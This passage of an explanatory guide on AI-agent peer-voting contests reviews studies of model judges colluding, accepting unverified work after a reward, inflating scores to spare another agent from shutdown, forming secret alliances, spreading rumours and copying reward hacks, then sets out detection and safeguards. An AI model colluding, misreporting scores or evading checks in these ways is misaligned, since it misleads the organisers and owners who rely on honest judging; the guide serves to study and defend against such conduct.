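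### Presenting the entries

The effect of order is easier to correct. If each agent compares entries in pairs, it can judge every pair twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdict changes. Awuni and colleagues show that this cancels the preference for a position, but with their judges it would have turned more than half of all comparisons into ties, including some where the judge had a real preference. For our contest, giving each agent its five entries in a different random order takes less computation. Position then adds some noise but doesn't systematically favour anyone.

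The organiser can reduce the effects of style and length by asking for every description in the same short format, with fixed headings and a word limit. She could also have one model rewrite all the descriptions. The story-ingredient experiment suggests that self-preference can disappear when style is removed, though choosing from a list is very different from describing a software project. Rewriting could introduce errors, and it would give every entry the style of the model that rewrote it. Judges related to that model might then favour all the entries slightly more, which is harmless as long as they favour them all equally.

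## Collusion and leniency that arise between model judges

Agents that prefer text in their own style can skew a vote even if they have never dealt with each other. Agents that judge one another repeatedly might also become lenient with each other. In the cases described so far, something usually prompted the agents to cheat, such as a public offer to exchange votes or, for the ring members who marked outsiders down, instructions that mentioned an alliance. The organiser also needs to know whether agents with honest owners would start favouring each other without such a prompt.

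### Two agents and a rule they cannot follow

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had to check each other's work. In each round, both agents tested a short program against its description and recorded whether it had a bug. Each then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log, a record of everything the other had done with its tools. But the logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and each agent could send only two messages of 200 characters, so rejecting was the only verdict that followed the rule.

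The reward favoured acceptance because a verdict earned ten points if it was correct about whether the other agent had done its task properly, and usually the agent had. If agents get nine tasks in ten right, a judge that always accepts earns an average of nine points per verdict, compared with one point for a judge that always rejects.

The game comes from a 2026 study by Shi, Zhang and Yang, who counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted, and a run as collusive if it had at least one such round. According to Cahyono, they found collusion in 94 per cent of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to relax the rule, while in others one agent relaxed it privately.

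Cahyono tested what keeps this behaviour going once it has started. Each pair of agents played until both had accepted in two rounds. Cahyono then saved their memories and restarted the game from that point many times, making one change each time, so that each pair could be compared with itself. The experiment used three models, with 15 saved histories each, and 1,325 runs in total. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the rounds after each change.

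| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Ten-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
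| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In separate pairs that never received a reward, the two agents never both accepted, so the reward seems to have started the behaviour. Stopping the rewards later made little difference to two of the models, even when every round opened with a notice that rewards had ended. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell, but in only 8 of its 15 histories.

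The penalty of ten points for every acceptance without a complete log may have been too small to be a fair test. If a wrong verdict scored zero, the penalty lowered the score for accepting sound work to zero, the same as for rejecting it, so the agents had little to lose by carrying on. An audit message that named the violation worked much better on GPT-6-Luna, but had only a modest effect on the other two models.

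To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact. Without a reward, the newcomer always rejected, but its partner still accepted unverified work in 73 per cent of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. With the reward, the newcomer learned to accept too. Within five rounds, both agents had accepted twice in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always reached this point, with or without an experienced partner. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

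Wiping both memories ended the behaviour in every history, but wiping only part of them did not reliably end it. Deleting the agents' old messages stopped the behaviour completely in GPT-6-Luna and had no effect on DeepSeek, while both agents in Gemini pairs still accepted in 45 per cent of rounds. Deleting the agents' private reflections, or the reasons recorded with each verdict, did not completely stop the behaviour in any of the three models.

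The most effective change was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono lifted the message limit so the agents could send complete logs, then made one agent's work faulty. The experienced partners accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces of work, and agents with wiped memories accepted none.

### Is this really collusion?

Cahyono's agents took merit into account, unlike members of a collusion ring. The work they accepted was usually sound, and they rejected nearly all the faulty work once they could see the evidence. Only 9 of the 45 pairs had made an explicit agreement by the time both agents first accepted. In one of these pairs, a Gemini agent wrote "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", which still makes acceptance depend on the work.

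The agents that kept accepting after their partner was replaced are also hard to describe as trading favours, because they got nothing in return. Without the reward, the new partner rejected their work every time. Cahyono told some GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner with no memory of earlier rounds. A person returning a favour would probably have noticed such a change, but these agents accepted just as often as agents whose partner had been replaced without notice, and none of their 146 stated reasons mentioned it.

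The partner's behaviour had some influence. GPT-6-Luna's acceptance rate fell from 88 to 73 per cent when its partner rejected everything, and Gemini's fell from 100 to 56 per cent. This could be a weak form of reciprocity, or the partner may have reminded each model of the rule.

Cahyono calls the initial acceptance a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and treats its persistence after the reward ends as the problem. That seems right to me, though "collusion" is a misleading name for what looks more like a shared habit of skipping a check. The habit could be dangerous even without favouritism, because a contest owner who knows that judges accept summaries can write a good summary of a project that doesn't run. Cahyono planted faulty work only after lifting the message limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it would have passed when judges saw only a short summary.

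The results may also overstate how persistent collusion is. Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily. The agents also had complete transcripts, while a typical contest agent keeps only short notes.

### When a low score would shut down another model

Model judges also inflate scores to protect another agent from a bad outcome, according to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), which tested eight models. The supplement to a follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the scoring test. An agent at a fictional company marks 20 answers by a second agent. Company policy is to shut down any agent whose average falls below a threshold (80 per cent for factual questions). Honest marking would put the second agent's average below the threshold.

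Before marking, the judge reads a memory of earlier trust games with the second agent, unrelated to the current task. The memory gives that agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting the second agent (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

All eight models protected the other agent in at least some of the paper's tests, and they did so more when it had been cooperative. The highest rate, 99 per cent, is the maximum across several kinds of test, some of them unrelated to scoring, so it can't be used to estimate how often judges inflate scores. The effect of past cooperation is more informative, because a judge that was just bad at marking would make the same mistakes whatever its memory contained.

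A judge may need very little leniency to save another agent. If 14 of the 20 answers are right, the agent scores 70 per cent, and the judge can raise that to 80 by passing just two wrong answers. Anyone who checked only a few of the marks could easily miss both.

Other researchers repeated the tests on five of the models, with 50 runs per condition, and mostly found the same pattern. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When the original team reran its Gemini 3 Flash tests with the same software, its results also differed from its published ones. Google may have changed the model since, so an organiser who tests a model before a contest can't be sure that the results will still apply when voting starts.

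To test whether the leniency is a form of loyalty between AI systems, the replication also replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the judges were about as lenient towards the human as towards the agent. A simpler explanation is that the models, like human examiners, are reluctant to cause serious harm to a colleague, especially one they have reason to like. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group behind the original study, describes "peer-preservation" as a label for the behaviour and makes no claim about genuine intent.

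The test may also exaggerate what would happen in an ordinary contest. A model that reads about an old friendship and a pending shutdown may treat the task as a story about loyalty. The two agents also had the same model name, so some of the leniency could have been a preference for the judge's own model family. However, the result with human employees suggests that leniency doesn't require a shared family.

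In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave shutdown decisions to four models and found that some overrode the rules, some refused on principle and some complied fully. An organiser can see a refusal and ask another agent to judge the entry, but an inflated score is harder to spot because it looks like any other score.

Leniency towards everyone does little harm when the organiser only compares entries, because the ranking stays the same if every judge adds a point to every entry. It does more harm when there is a pass mark, such as when a marketplace removes agents that score below a certain level. Leniency based on past cooperation is worse because it can change both the ranking and who passes. In a weekly contest, agents that had worked well together would give one another higher scores, much as members of a collusion ring do.

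### Private channels in cooperative tasks

Two recent studies gave agents a way to talk privately and measured how they used it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the contest organiser of the same name mentioned earlier, studied agents working together on tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software work and transferring hospital patients. Two agents in each group got a private channel besides the public one, with no instruction to favour each other. In another version, the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward.

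Nakamura and colleagues measured collusion separately in the agents' messages and in their outcomes. A model judge read the messages and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. For outcomes, they calculated how much more reward each agent could have earned by acting differently while the others' actions stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if this shortfall was smaller, on average, for its members than for the other agents.

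| | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage over the version without a private channel | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least one point higher for collusion | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given a private channel. The 11 models in the first column are weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to end up above or below zero, 11 or more of the 19 would end up above zero about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time.

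The study's example of unprompted collusion also looks innocent. One agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests avoiding duplicates, as a good colleague would. The private channel gave the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this extra room from that of secrecy.

Agents often planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which the study calls "collusion on paper". Across models, the correlation between how collusive the messages looked and how much advantage the agents gained was slightly negative, both with and without instructions to collude. One reason may be that a hospital's patient transfers are hard to rig. Pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than pairs that had to work around it.

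Lies had clearer effects. Pairs told to collude often did better when they presented bad advice to the other agents as helpful. In a test of false rumours, when more agents repeated the same claim about a colleague, more of the others believed it, although the group's overall result changed less. Several agents in a peer vote could similarly spread a rumour that a rival's project doesn't work.

### Secret alliances between competitors

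Collusion is easier when an agent can help its partner by doing nothing. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), four agents played a bluffing game called Liar's Bar. A player plays cards face down and claims they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. Two players can therefore protect each other by never challenging their partner's claims.

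The researchers first offered agents one of two secret tools, either a private channel or strategic hints to share with a partner. They told the agents explicitly that the tool was unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner accepted too. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger of two Qwen2.5 models always refused.

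When the description was neutral and didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. A model that refuses an obvious offer to cheat may therefore still accept a chance to "coordinate privately before the vote". Explicit ethical warnings reduced acceptance to between 0 and 16 per cent among the larger models.

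The high acceptance rates may mean only that most of the models accept whatever they are offered, since the same ten accepted fair tools, open to every player, at least 95 per cent of the time. Removing the instruction to maximise points and survival cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100 to 14 per cent, but the model still accepted the private channel every time.

The agents' use of the channel is better evidence of collusion. Of 1,869 private messages in Liar's Bar, about 74 per cent contained a pact not to challenge each other, and 80 per cent shared the sender's hidden cards. The pacts affected play, as the partners' challenge rate fell from 98 to 31 per cent and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. Rewards were less equal with the channel (0.60) than without any tool (0.74), on a scale where 1 means equal rewards for all four players.

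The hints also made rewards less equal, but this is weaker evidence of what agents do unprompted, because the hints included instructions for partners not to challenge each other. All the gameplay results come from four small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each version ran with only three random seeds. Stronger agents might collude more effectively or refuse more often.

A peer vote is more like Liar's Bar than hospital scheduling, because a judge can give an ally a high score without planning or relying on anyone else's actions. An agreement between judges is therefore likely to change the scores, and a promise to "support each other's entries" is more worrying than Nakamura and colleagues' results on talk suggest.

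### Cheating rates vary widely, and cheating spreads

How often agents break rules depends heavily on the model, even among models from the same company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Among Google's models, the rate was 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8 per cent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

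The rates from these tests are more relevant to whether an agent will follow instructions when a shortcut is available, such as scoring an entry without opening it, than to favouritism between judges, which the tests don't measure. In one scenario, for example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. A model that rarely does this could still score another agent too leniently.

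Even a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat after seeing another agent do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated too. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected, although only 34 per cent cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

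The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An organiser who catches an agent inflating scores should therefore be careful about posting the details where other agents will read them, and can explain the case to the other agents' owners instead.

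### Giving judges less reason to be lenient

The organiser should first check that judges can follow her rules. Circle's contest had a small version of Cahyono's problem, since its scoring threshold could clash with its vote quota. An agent that can't run code also can't follow a rule that judges must run every project. The organiser can provide the files judges need, keep them short enough for every agent to read in full, and add a "could not check" option that carries no penalty. Without that option, an honest judge has to choose between making a false statement and missing the quota.

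She can also leave the consequences of a score out of the judging instructions. An agent needs only the criteria and the entry, and the server can apply any pass mark afterwards. Hiding the pass mark prevents a lenient judge from working out how many points would save an entry. But owners are entitled to know the rules, and an agent with web access could find them on the contest's public page. Asking for a ranking of the five entries removes general leniency even if judges know the pass mark, because a judge can't put all five first.

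Memory is harder to control because it belongs to the agent's owner. The organiser can't wipe it, but she can hide who made each entry and give entries new code names in every contest, so that an agent can't use its notes about past dealings to decide whom to favour. She could also ask owners to have their agents judge in a fresh session that contains only the entries and the criteria. Cahyono's results suggest that this session should leave out all earlier verdicts, reasons and messages, since deleting only some of them often failed. The agent can still keep a separate note that it has two votes left to cast.

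Stricter control would require the organiser to run the judging sessions on her own server. Owners would supply the instructions and choose a model, and the server would start each session with an empty memory. The organiser would have to pay for the computing, and agents would lose any special tools their owners had built.

Private messages make judges' opinions less independent, so the organiser can switch off direct messages between agents during voting and collect factual questions about entries on a public page. If messages have to stay on, the organiser can audit them. Nakamura and colleagues found that this significantly reduced collusion, as did checking agents' claims against shared records.

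A determined owner can get around all of this, for example by emailing another owner. But unplanned leniency should be much easier to prevent, because an agent that isn't trying to collude has no reason to look for another channel.

None of these experiments measured how much hiding the consequences would help in a real contest, but an organiser could easily test it by giving all sixty agents the same weak entry and telling a random half that a low score would remove its maker from the platform. If individual scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of two, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of about half a point. If the informed half scored the entry more than a point higher, that would be fairly good evidence that knowing the consequences makes these judges more lenient.

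## Checking the votes for manipulation

The organiser has two days between the provisional result and the prizes to check the votes. She can look for suspicious patterns, seek a different kind of evidence about the agents involved, and then decide what to do with their votes and entries.

The organizer has to set up record-keeping before voting opens. For each ballot, the server should store the account, the time, the scores, the written reasons, the order in which the agent saw the entries and whether it opened them. It should also keep ballots that agents later replace, because five accounts that switch to the same entry in the last minute may leave no other trace. Stack Exchange could find and delete its duplicate votes because its database held individual votes, not just totals.

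### Does a judge's ranking help its own entry?

A ranking alone rarely shows that an agent has marked its rivals down, because any order of five entries could be an honest opinion. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a test based on how each ranking affects the judge's own entry.

1. For each judge, the organiser works out where its own entry finishes, and where it would finish on average if the judge had ranked the same rivals at random. If Ana's entry comes ninth but would have averaged tenth, her ranking gained her one place.
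2. She adds up these gains over all the judges.
3. She shuffles the authorship, pretending that each judge made some other entry that it didn't review, and adds up the gains again. She repeats this at least a hundred times.
4. If the real total is higher than about 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, she concludes that some judges helped themselves.

If judges give their own entries no special treatment, the real authorship is statistically no different from the shuffled versions, so the test raises a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time.

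Stelmakh and colleagues tried the test on 55 students who were told to cheat. In each round, a student played one of twenty authors and ranked four rivals whose true quality she knew. At first, half of the students whose strategy was clear reversed the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96 per cent put their closest competitors last, which does help.

| Share of trials in which the test detected cheating | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
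|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trusted rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without trusted rankings | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The test used the trusted rankings, which came from outside the game, to measure what each student would have gained against honest competitors. Without them, the test detects only cheating that worked, and cheating often fails when everyone does it. In the fifth round, the students knew they were playing one another. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the low figures to an unlucky assignment of judges, because the test did better in simulations with other assignments.

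An organiser with trusted rankings of all sixty entries wouldn't need a peer vote, but rough rankings may be enough for the test. It still worked when the trusted rankings reversed about a quarter of the pairs that were three places apart, so the organiser could perhaps get them from a few model judges of her own.

The test requires random assignment, and it can't identify individual cheats or detect favours to allies. It can also flag honest votes as cheating, because an owner who chose one design for a trading tool may sincerely rate rival tools with a different design lower. The test has no use under an impartial rule, but it can help the organiser decide whether the next contest needs one.

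### Dense groups in the voting graph

To look for rings, the organiser can draw a dot for each agent and an arrow from each voter to every agent it supports. A ring appears as a group with unusually many arrows between its members.

When agents choose what to vote for, a ring can show up in the number of votes its members give one another. Suppose sixty agents cast five votes each. Six agents who all vote for one another exchange thirty votes, while six who vote at random exchange 2.5 on average. But a ring can hide by trading fewer votes. If each member gives only two of its five votes to allies, the ring exchanges twelve. Of the roughly 50 million possible groups of six, around thirty would exchange at least twelve votes by chance, so the count alone would not single out the ring. Each member would still gain about 1.6 votes compared with random voting.

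Conferences have the same problem with bids. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, added artificial collusion rings to real bids from one conference and to a larger, partly synthetic set. They ran several programs that search for dense groups. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best program's output overlapped with the ring by only 31 per cent on average. Overlap is the number of colluders found divided by the number of people in the ring, the output or both. A program that flagged six of the ten colluders and eight honest reviewers would score 6/18, or 33 per cent.

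The detection programs failed even though no honest group the size of the colluding ring was as dense. They aren't given the ring's size, so they have to compare it with honest groups of every size, and one program consistently picked groups that were far too big. Undetected colluders reviewed up to 30 per cent of the ring's papers.

Zhou and colleagues ran similar programs on their simulated conference, with and without collusion. One program caught 16 of the 18 colluders but flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers. In the version without collusion, it flagged 17 of the same 18 people, because they had similar expertise and bid on one another's papers anyway. Another program counted only the strongest bids and flagged about four reviewers. Three of them were colluders, but it missed the other fifteen. Zhou and colleagues chose that filter knowing that their colluders always used the strongest bid.

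If the organiser assigns the judges, the arrows show only the result of her draw. She can instead compare each score with the other four judges' scores for the same entry, and look for pairs of owners whose agents repeatedly score each other higher than the other judges do.

### Bursts of votes

The timing of votes can also reveal cheating. *Off the Cuff Voter Fraud Detection* (2010) shows votes from an online contest that arrived at almost constant intervals, as they would from a program that votes, clears its cookies and votes again. The post calls the method "woefully inadequate" on its own. It is even weaker in a contest among agents, because honest voters are also programs and their votes can arrive at regular intervals too.

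A more useful sign is several accounts acting together. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) recorded 11,874 Moltbook agents over 30 days and looked for bursts, in which at least five agents commented or voted on a post within ten minutes. It found 5,479 bursts, lasting four minutes on average. Posts with a burst received about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts without one, and appeared more than three times as often in snapshots of the site's feeds. When the researchers excluded accounts linked to the platform, 2,375 posts remained, with four to five times the engagement and twice the appearances of similar posts without a burst.

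The comparison of engagement is partly circular, because a post needs reactions from five agents to count as coordinated. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 55 per cent of Moltbook posts had no comments, so posts with bursts would have more engagement even if the agents acted independently. Mukherjee and colleagues don't claim that the bursts caused the extra attention, and they warn that their labels for suspicious activity, which rely partly on Moltbook's spam marks, are unverified.

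Honest agents also produce bursts. In Zhang, Mei and colleagues' data, nine in ten posts that drew replies got the first within a minute. In our contest, agents with a half-hour heartbeat would all wake within thirty minutes of the opening, and many would vote straight away. If an entry got 13 votes in that half hour, at least five must have arrived within the same ten minutes. Under *MoltGraph*'s rule, nearly every clear winner would look coordinated.

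The organiser can allow for this by randomly swapping vote times among agents with the same heartbeat interval and counting how often equally tight bursts appear. A burst that almost never appears in the shuffled data deserves a closer look. But a patient owner can easily avoid creating a burst by spreading six accounts' votes over two days. In *Undetectable micro serial downvoting*, a Stack Exchange user complains that someone downvoted the same person slowly enough to escape the site's automatic checks.

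### Copied comments

If agents have to give written reasons for their votes, the organiser can search the reasons for copies. On Moltbook, 51 per cent of comments were exact duplicates and one text appeared 10,637 times, so copying alone proved little. One of the clearer cases was an operation that posted the same message about a digital token 2,411 times under 136 names.

Checking for identical reasons catches only careless owners, because a language model can easily reword the same praise for each agent. Honest agents that run on the same model may also use similar phrases without any contact. The organiser can measure how similar by having that model judge the entry in several fresh sessions. Two agents' reasons are suspicious only if they resemble each other more than the reasons from those sessions do.

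### Recounting without a suspect group

A removal test recounts the votes without one voter or group. For example, Xiong and colleagues recalculated agents' scores without suspected Sybils. A change in the result shows that the removed voters had influence, but not that they cheated. If third place is one vote ahead of fourth, removing any agent that voted only for the third-placed entry produces a tie.

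The test gives stronger evidence when the organiser picks the group for a reason unrelated to the votes. Suppose five accounts have the same funder, and all five voted for an entry that received ten votes. The chance that five randomly chosen agents would all have supported it is about one in 20,000. But if she searches the votes for five accounts that all supported the entry, she will always find some, because an entry with ten votes has 252 different sets of five supporters.

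### How many flagged agents are guilty?

When few agents cheat, most of the agents flagged by even a fairly accurate test can be innocent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents collude, and a test flags 80 per cent of colluders and 5 per cent of honest agents. It flags 16 colluders and 49 honest agents, so about three quarters of the flagged agents are innocent.

A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Of the 65 flagged agents, about 13 colluders and two or three honest agents would fail both tests. But if half of the 49 honest agents were flagged because they run on the same model and wake on the same schedule, and the second test flags them for the same reason, about two thirds of the agents that fail both tests are honest.

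The organiser should look for confirmation outside the votes, such as shared funding, a common payout address or a public offer to trade votes. Requiring several signs shortens the list of suspects. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found at least one of four signs of a common owner in 3,734 Moltbook agents, but three or more in only 20 of them.

Small contests, including ours with 300 votes, have too little data for most of these tests. A reply in *Does a voting fraud detection script run during the private beta?* explains that odd patterns on a new Stack Exchange site mean little until there are more than a few hundred votes, because before then any user can look like another user's fake account.

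### How Stack Overflow reverses votes

Stack Overflow has removed suspicious votes automatically since December 2008. The company's *More Voting Anomalies* (2009) describes a daily script that cancels voting patterns too far outside the statistical norm and deletes fake accounts used for voting. At the time, Stack Overflow didn't ban or otherwise penalise the people responsible. It relied on undoing the votes every day until those people gave up.

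*Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) describes six kinds of voting fraud, identified from 1,697 posts discussing the problem. Voting rings came up most often. The paper also presents two programs for finding suspects. One looks for small groups that mostly answer one another's questions, so quickly that outsiders have little chance to join in. The other looks for users whose reputation jumps far more from one quarter to the next than is normal for active users.

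Stack Overflow had already taken reputation away from about 60 to 80 per cent of the users these programs flagged. This is limited evidence that the flags were correct, because many of those removals were also automatic guesses, and very active users have more chances to lose a few points. In the suspected groups, the site had often penalised only one or two members. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues conclude that the site missed the rest, but some of them may have been innocent.

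The script makes mistakes. In *How does the vote cancellation mechanism work?*, a user reports losing about 300 points after a reader who liked one answer upvoted several others. An agent that discovers an excellent owner, then reads and upvotes the rest of that owner's work, would look just as suspicious.

### What to do with the votes and the voters

The stronger the penalty, the more certain the organiser needs to be.

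| Response | Effect on a ring | Cost to an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the weight of suspect votes | The ring keeps half its gain | The agent loses half its influence |
| Void suspect votes | The ring loses its gain | The agent loses its influence, and entries it supported lose votes |
| Have new judges score the entry | The ring loses its gain unless the draw picks more allies | The entry has to do well twice |
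| Disqualify the entry | The ring loses its gain and its chance of a prize | The agent loses any prize it deserved |

In a small contest, the best first response to suspected manipulation is probably to have new judges rescore all the leading entries, because the organiser doesn't have to accuse anyone. She could give each of the top ten entries five new judges, drawn from agents with no known link to the owners, and award the prizes on the new scores alone. This takes 50 readings, compared with 300 for the original vote. Sabotage may already have pushed a good entry out of the top ten, so she should also include any entry whose low scores look suspicious.

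If she voids votes instead, she can cancel only the agent's suspect votes, all its votes for the same owner, or its whole ballot. Cancelling the whole ballot makes sense for a fake account, which should never have had one, but for a real agent that did one friend a favour, it would also remove honest votes for other entries.

Voiding votes and redoing scores don't deter anyone, because a cheat who is caught loses only what it gained by cheating. Some cases therefore have to end in disqualification or a ban. Zhou and colleagues report that AAAI warned its reviewers that confirmed collusion could lead to rejected papers and bans of several years. Stack Overflow's moderators have varied the penalty with what each person stood to lose. In a 2016 case that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote, a moderator deleted the account of a ring member who had contributed little else, while friends with better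 records were only warned and had their votes cancelled.

The agents that cast the suspect votes may themselves be victims. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker can run a Sybil attack by compromising other people's agents. If twenty agents followed instructions hidden in an entry, their votes would form a dense, sudden burst, but only the entry's owner would have cheated. A rival may also have sent the votes to get the entry disqualified. The organiser should disqualify an owner only if evidence connects that owner to the scheme.

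Before the organiser acts, the accused owner should see the evidence and have a chance to reply. A fluent reply is weak evidence, since an agent can write one whether or not the owner is guilty. Checkable facts are more useful, such as proof that two accounts with the same funder belong to different companies. Somebody who didn't run the test should decide the appeal, and the organiser should hold back the disputed prize until then, even if that takes longer than two days.

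### How much of the test to publish

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to evade. Stack Overflow said in 2009 that it had to be "coy" about its checks so that users wouldn't work around them. The details were still not public when a user asked about them in *Why do I have a reversal if I'm not very active?*. That user had lost points for votes that came days or months apart, and the person who replied could only guess that someone had intervened by hand.

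Cheats on Stack Overflow could still learn which votes escaped detection, because a vote that remained after the daily script ran had presumably passed its checks. They would learn much less from a contest that checks its votes only once, at the end. The organiser can therefore publish what conduct is forbidden, what kinds of records she keeps, the penalties and the appeal procedure, while keeping the exact thresholds secret until the prizes are final.

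However, if the thresholds are secret, she could change them after seeing the result to get rid of a winner she dislikes. To rule this out, she can publish a hash of her test program and its settings before voting opens, using the same hash function as in commit-reveal. After the contest she publishes the program and settings, and anyone can check that they match the hash. She should then choose new thresholds for the next contest. Committing to the tests in advance also stops her from running one after another until one flags a problem. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 64 per cent of honest contests.

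### Rehearsing the vote with simulated attackers

The organiser can measure her tests' error rates by rehearsing the contest with her own agents. Zhou and colleagues' method is a good one to follow. She creates sixty entries and sixty agents, with roughly the mix of models and heartbeat schedules she expects, and runs the vote with every agent honest. She then runs it again with the same entries, but tells six of the agents to collude. She counts how many of the six her tests catch, and checks whether the tests also flagged those agents in the honest run.

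One honest run isn't enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. Even if twenty honest runs produce no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The organiser needs 59 honest runs without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent. That many runs may be affordable with cheap models, and they can also reveal server faults and instructions that agents misread.

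The simulated attackers should get several attempts, with feedback after each. Of the students whose strategies Stelmakh and colleagues could classify, only 37 per cent targeted their closest rivals in the first round, so a rehearsal that stopped after one round would have missed most of what the students learned. The organiser should also vary the size of the rings and how many votes they trade, as Jecmen and colleagues did, because nobody knows how real rings behave.

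A rehearsal covers only attacks that somebody has thought of. The rings Zhou and colleagues simulated had two or three members, all running on one model, but a real owner might use fifty accounts or pay people outside the contest. Simulated honest agents are also too uniform if the organiser writes all their instructions herself. Real owners will add odd preferences, tools and schedules that set off false alarms. After the contest, she can replace some of the simulated ballots with real ones that passed the checks and rehearse again, though any dishonest ballots she missed will then count as honest. Zhou and colleagues warn that attackers can use the same simulations to practise avoiding detection, so she should keep her most successful simulated attacks private.
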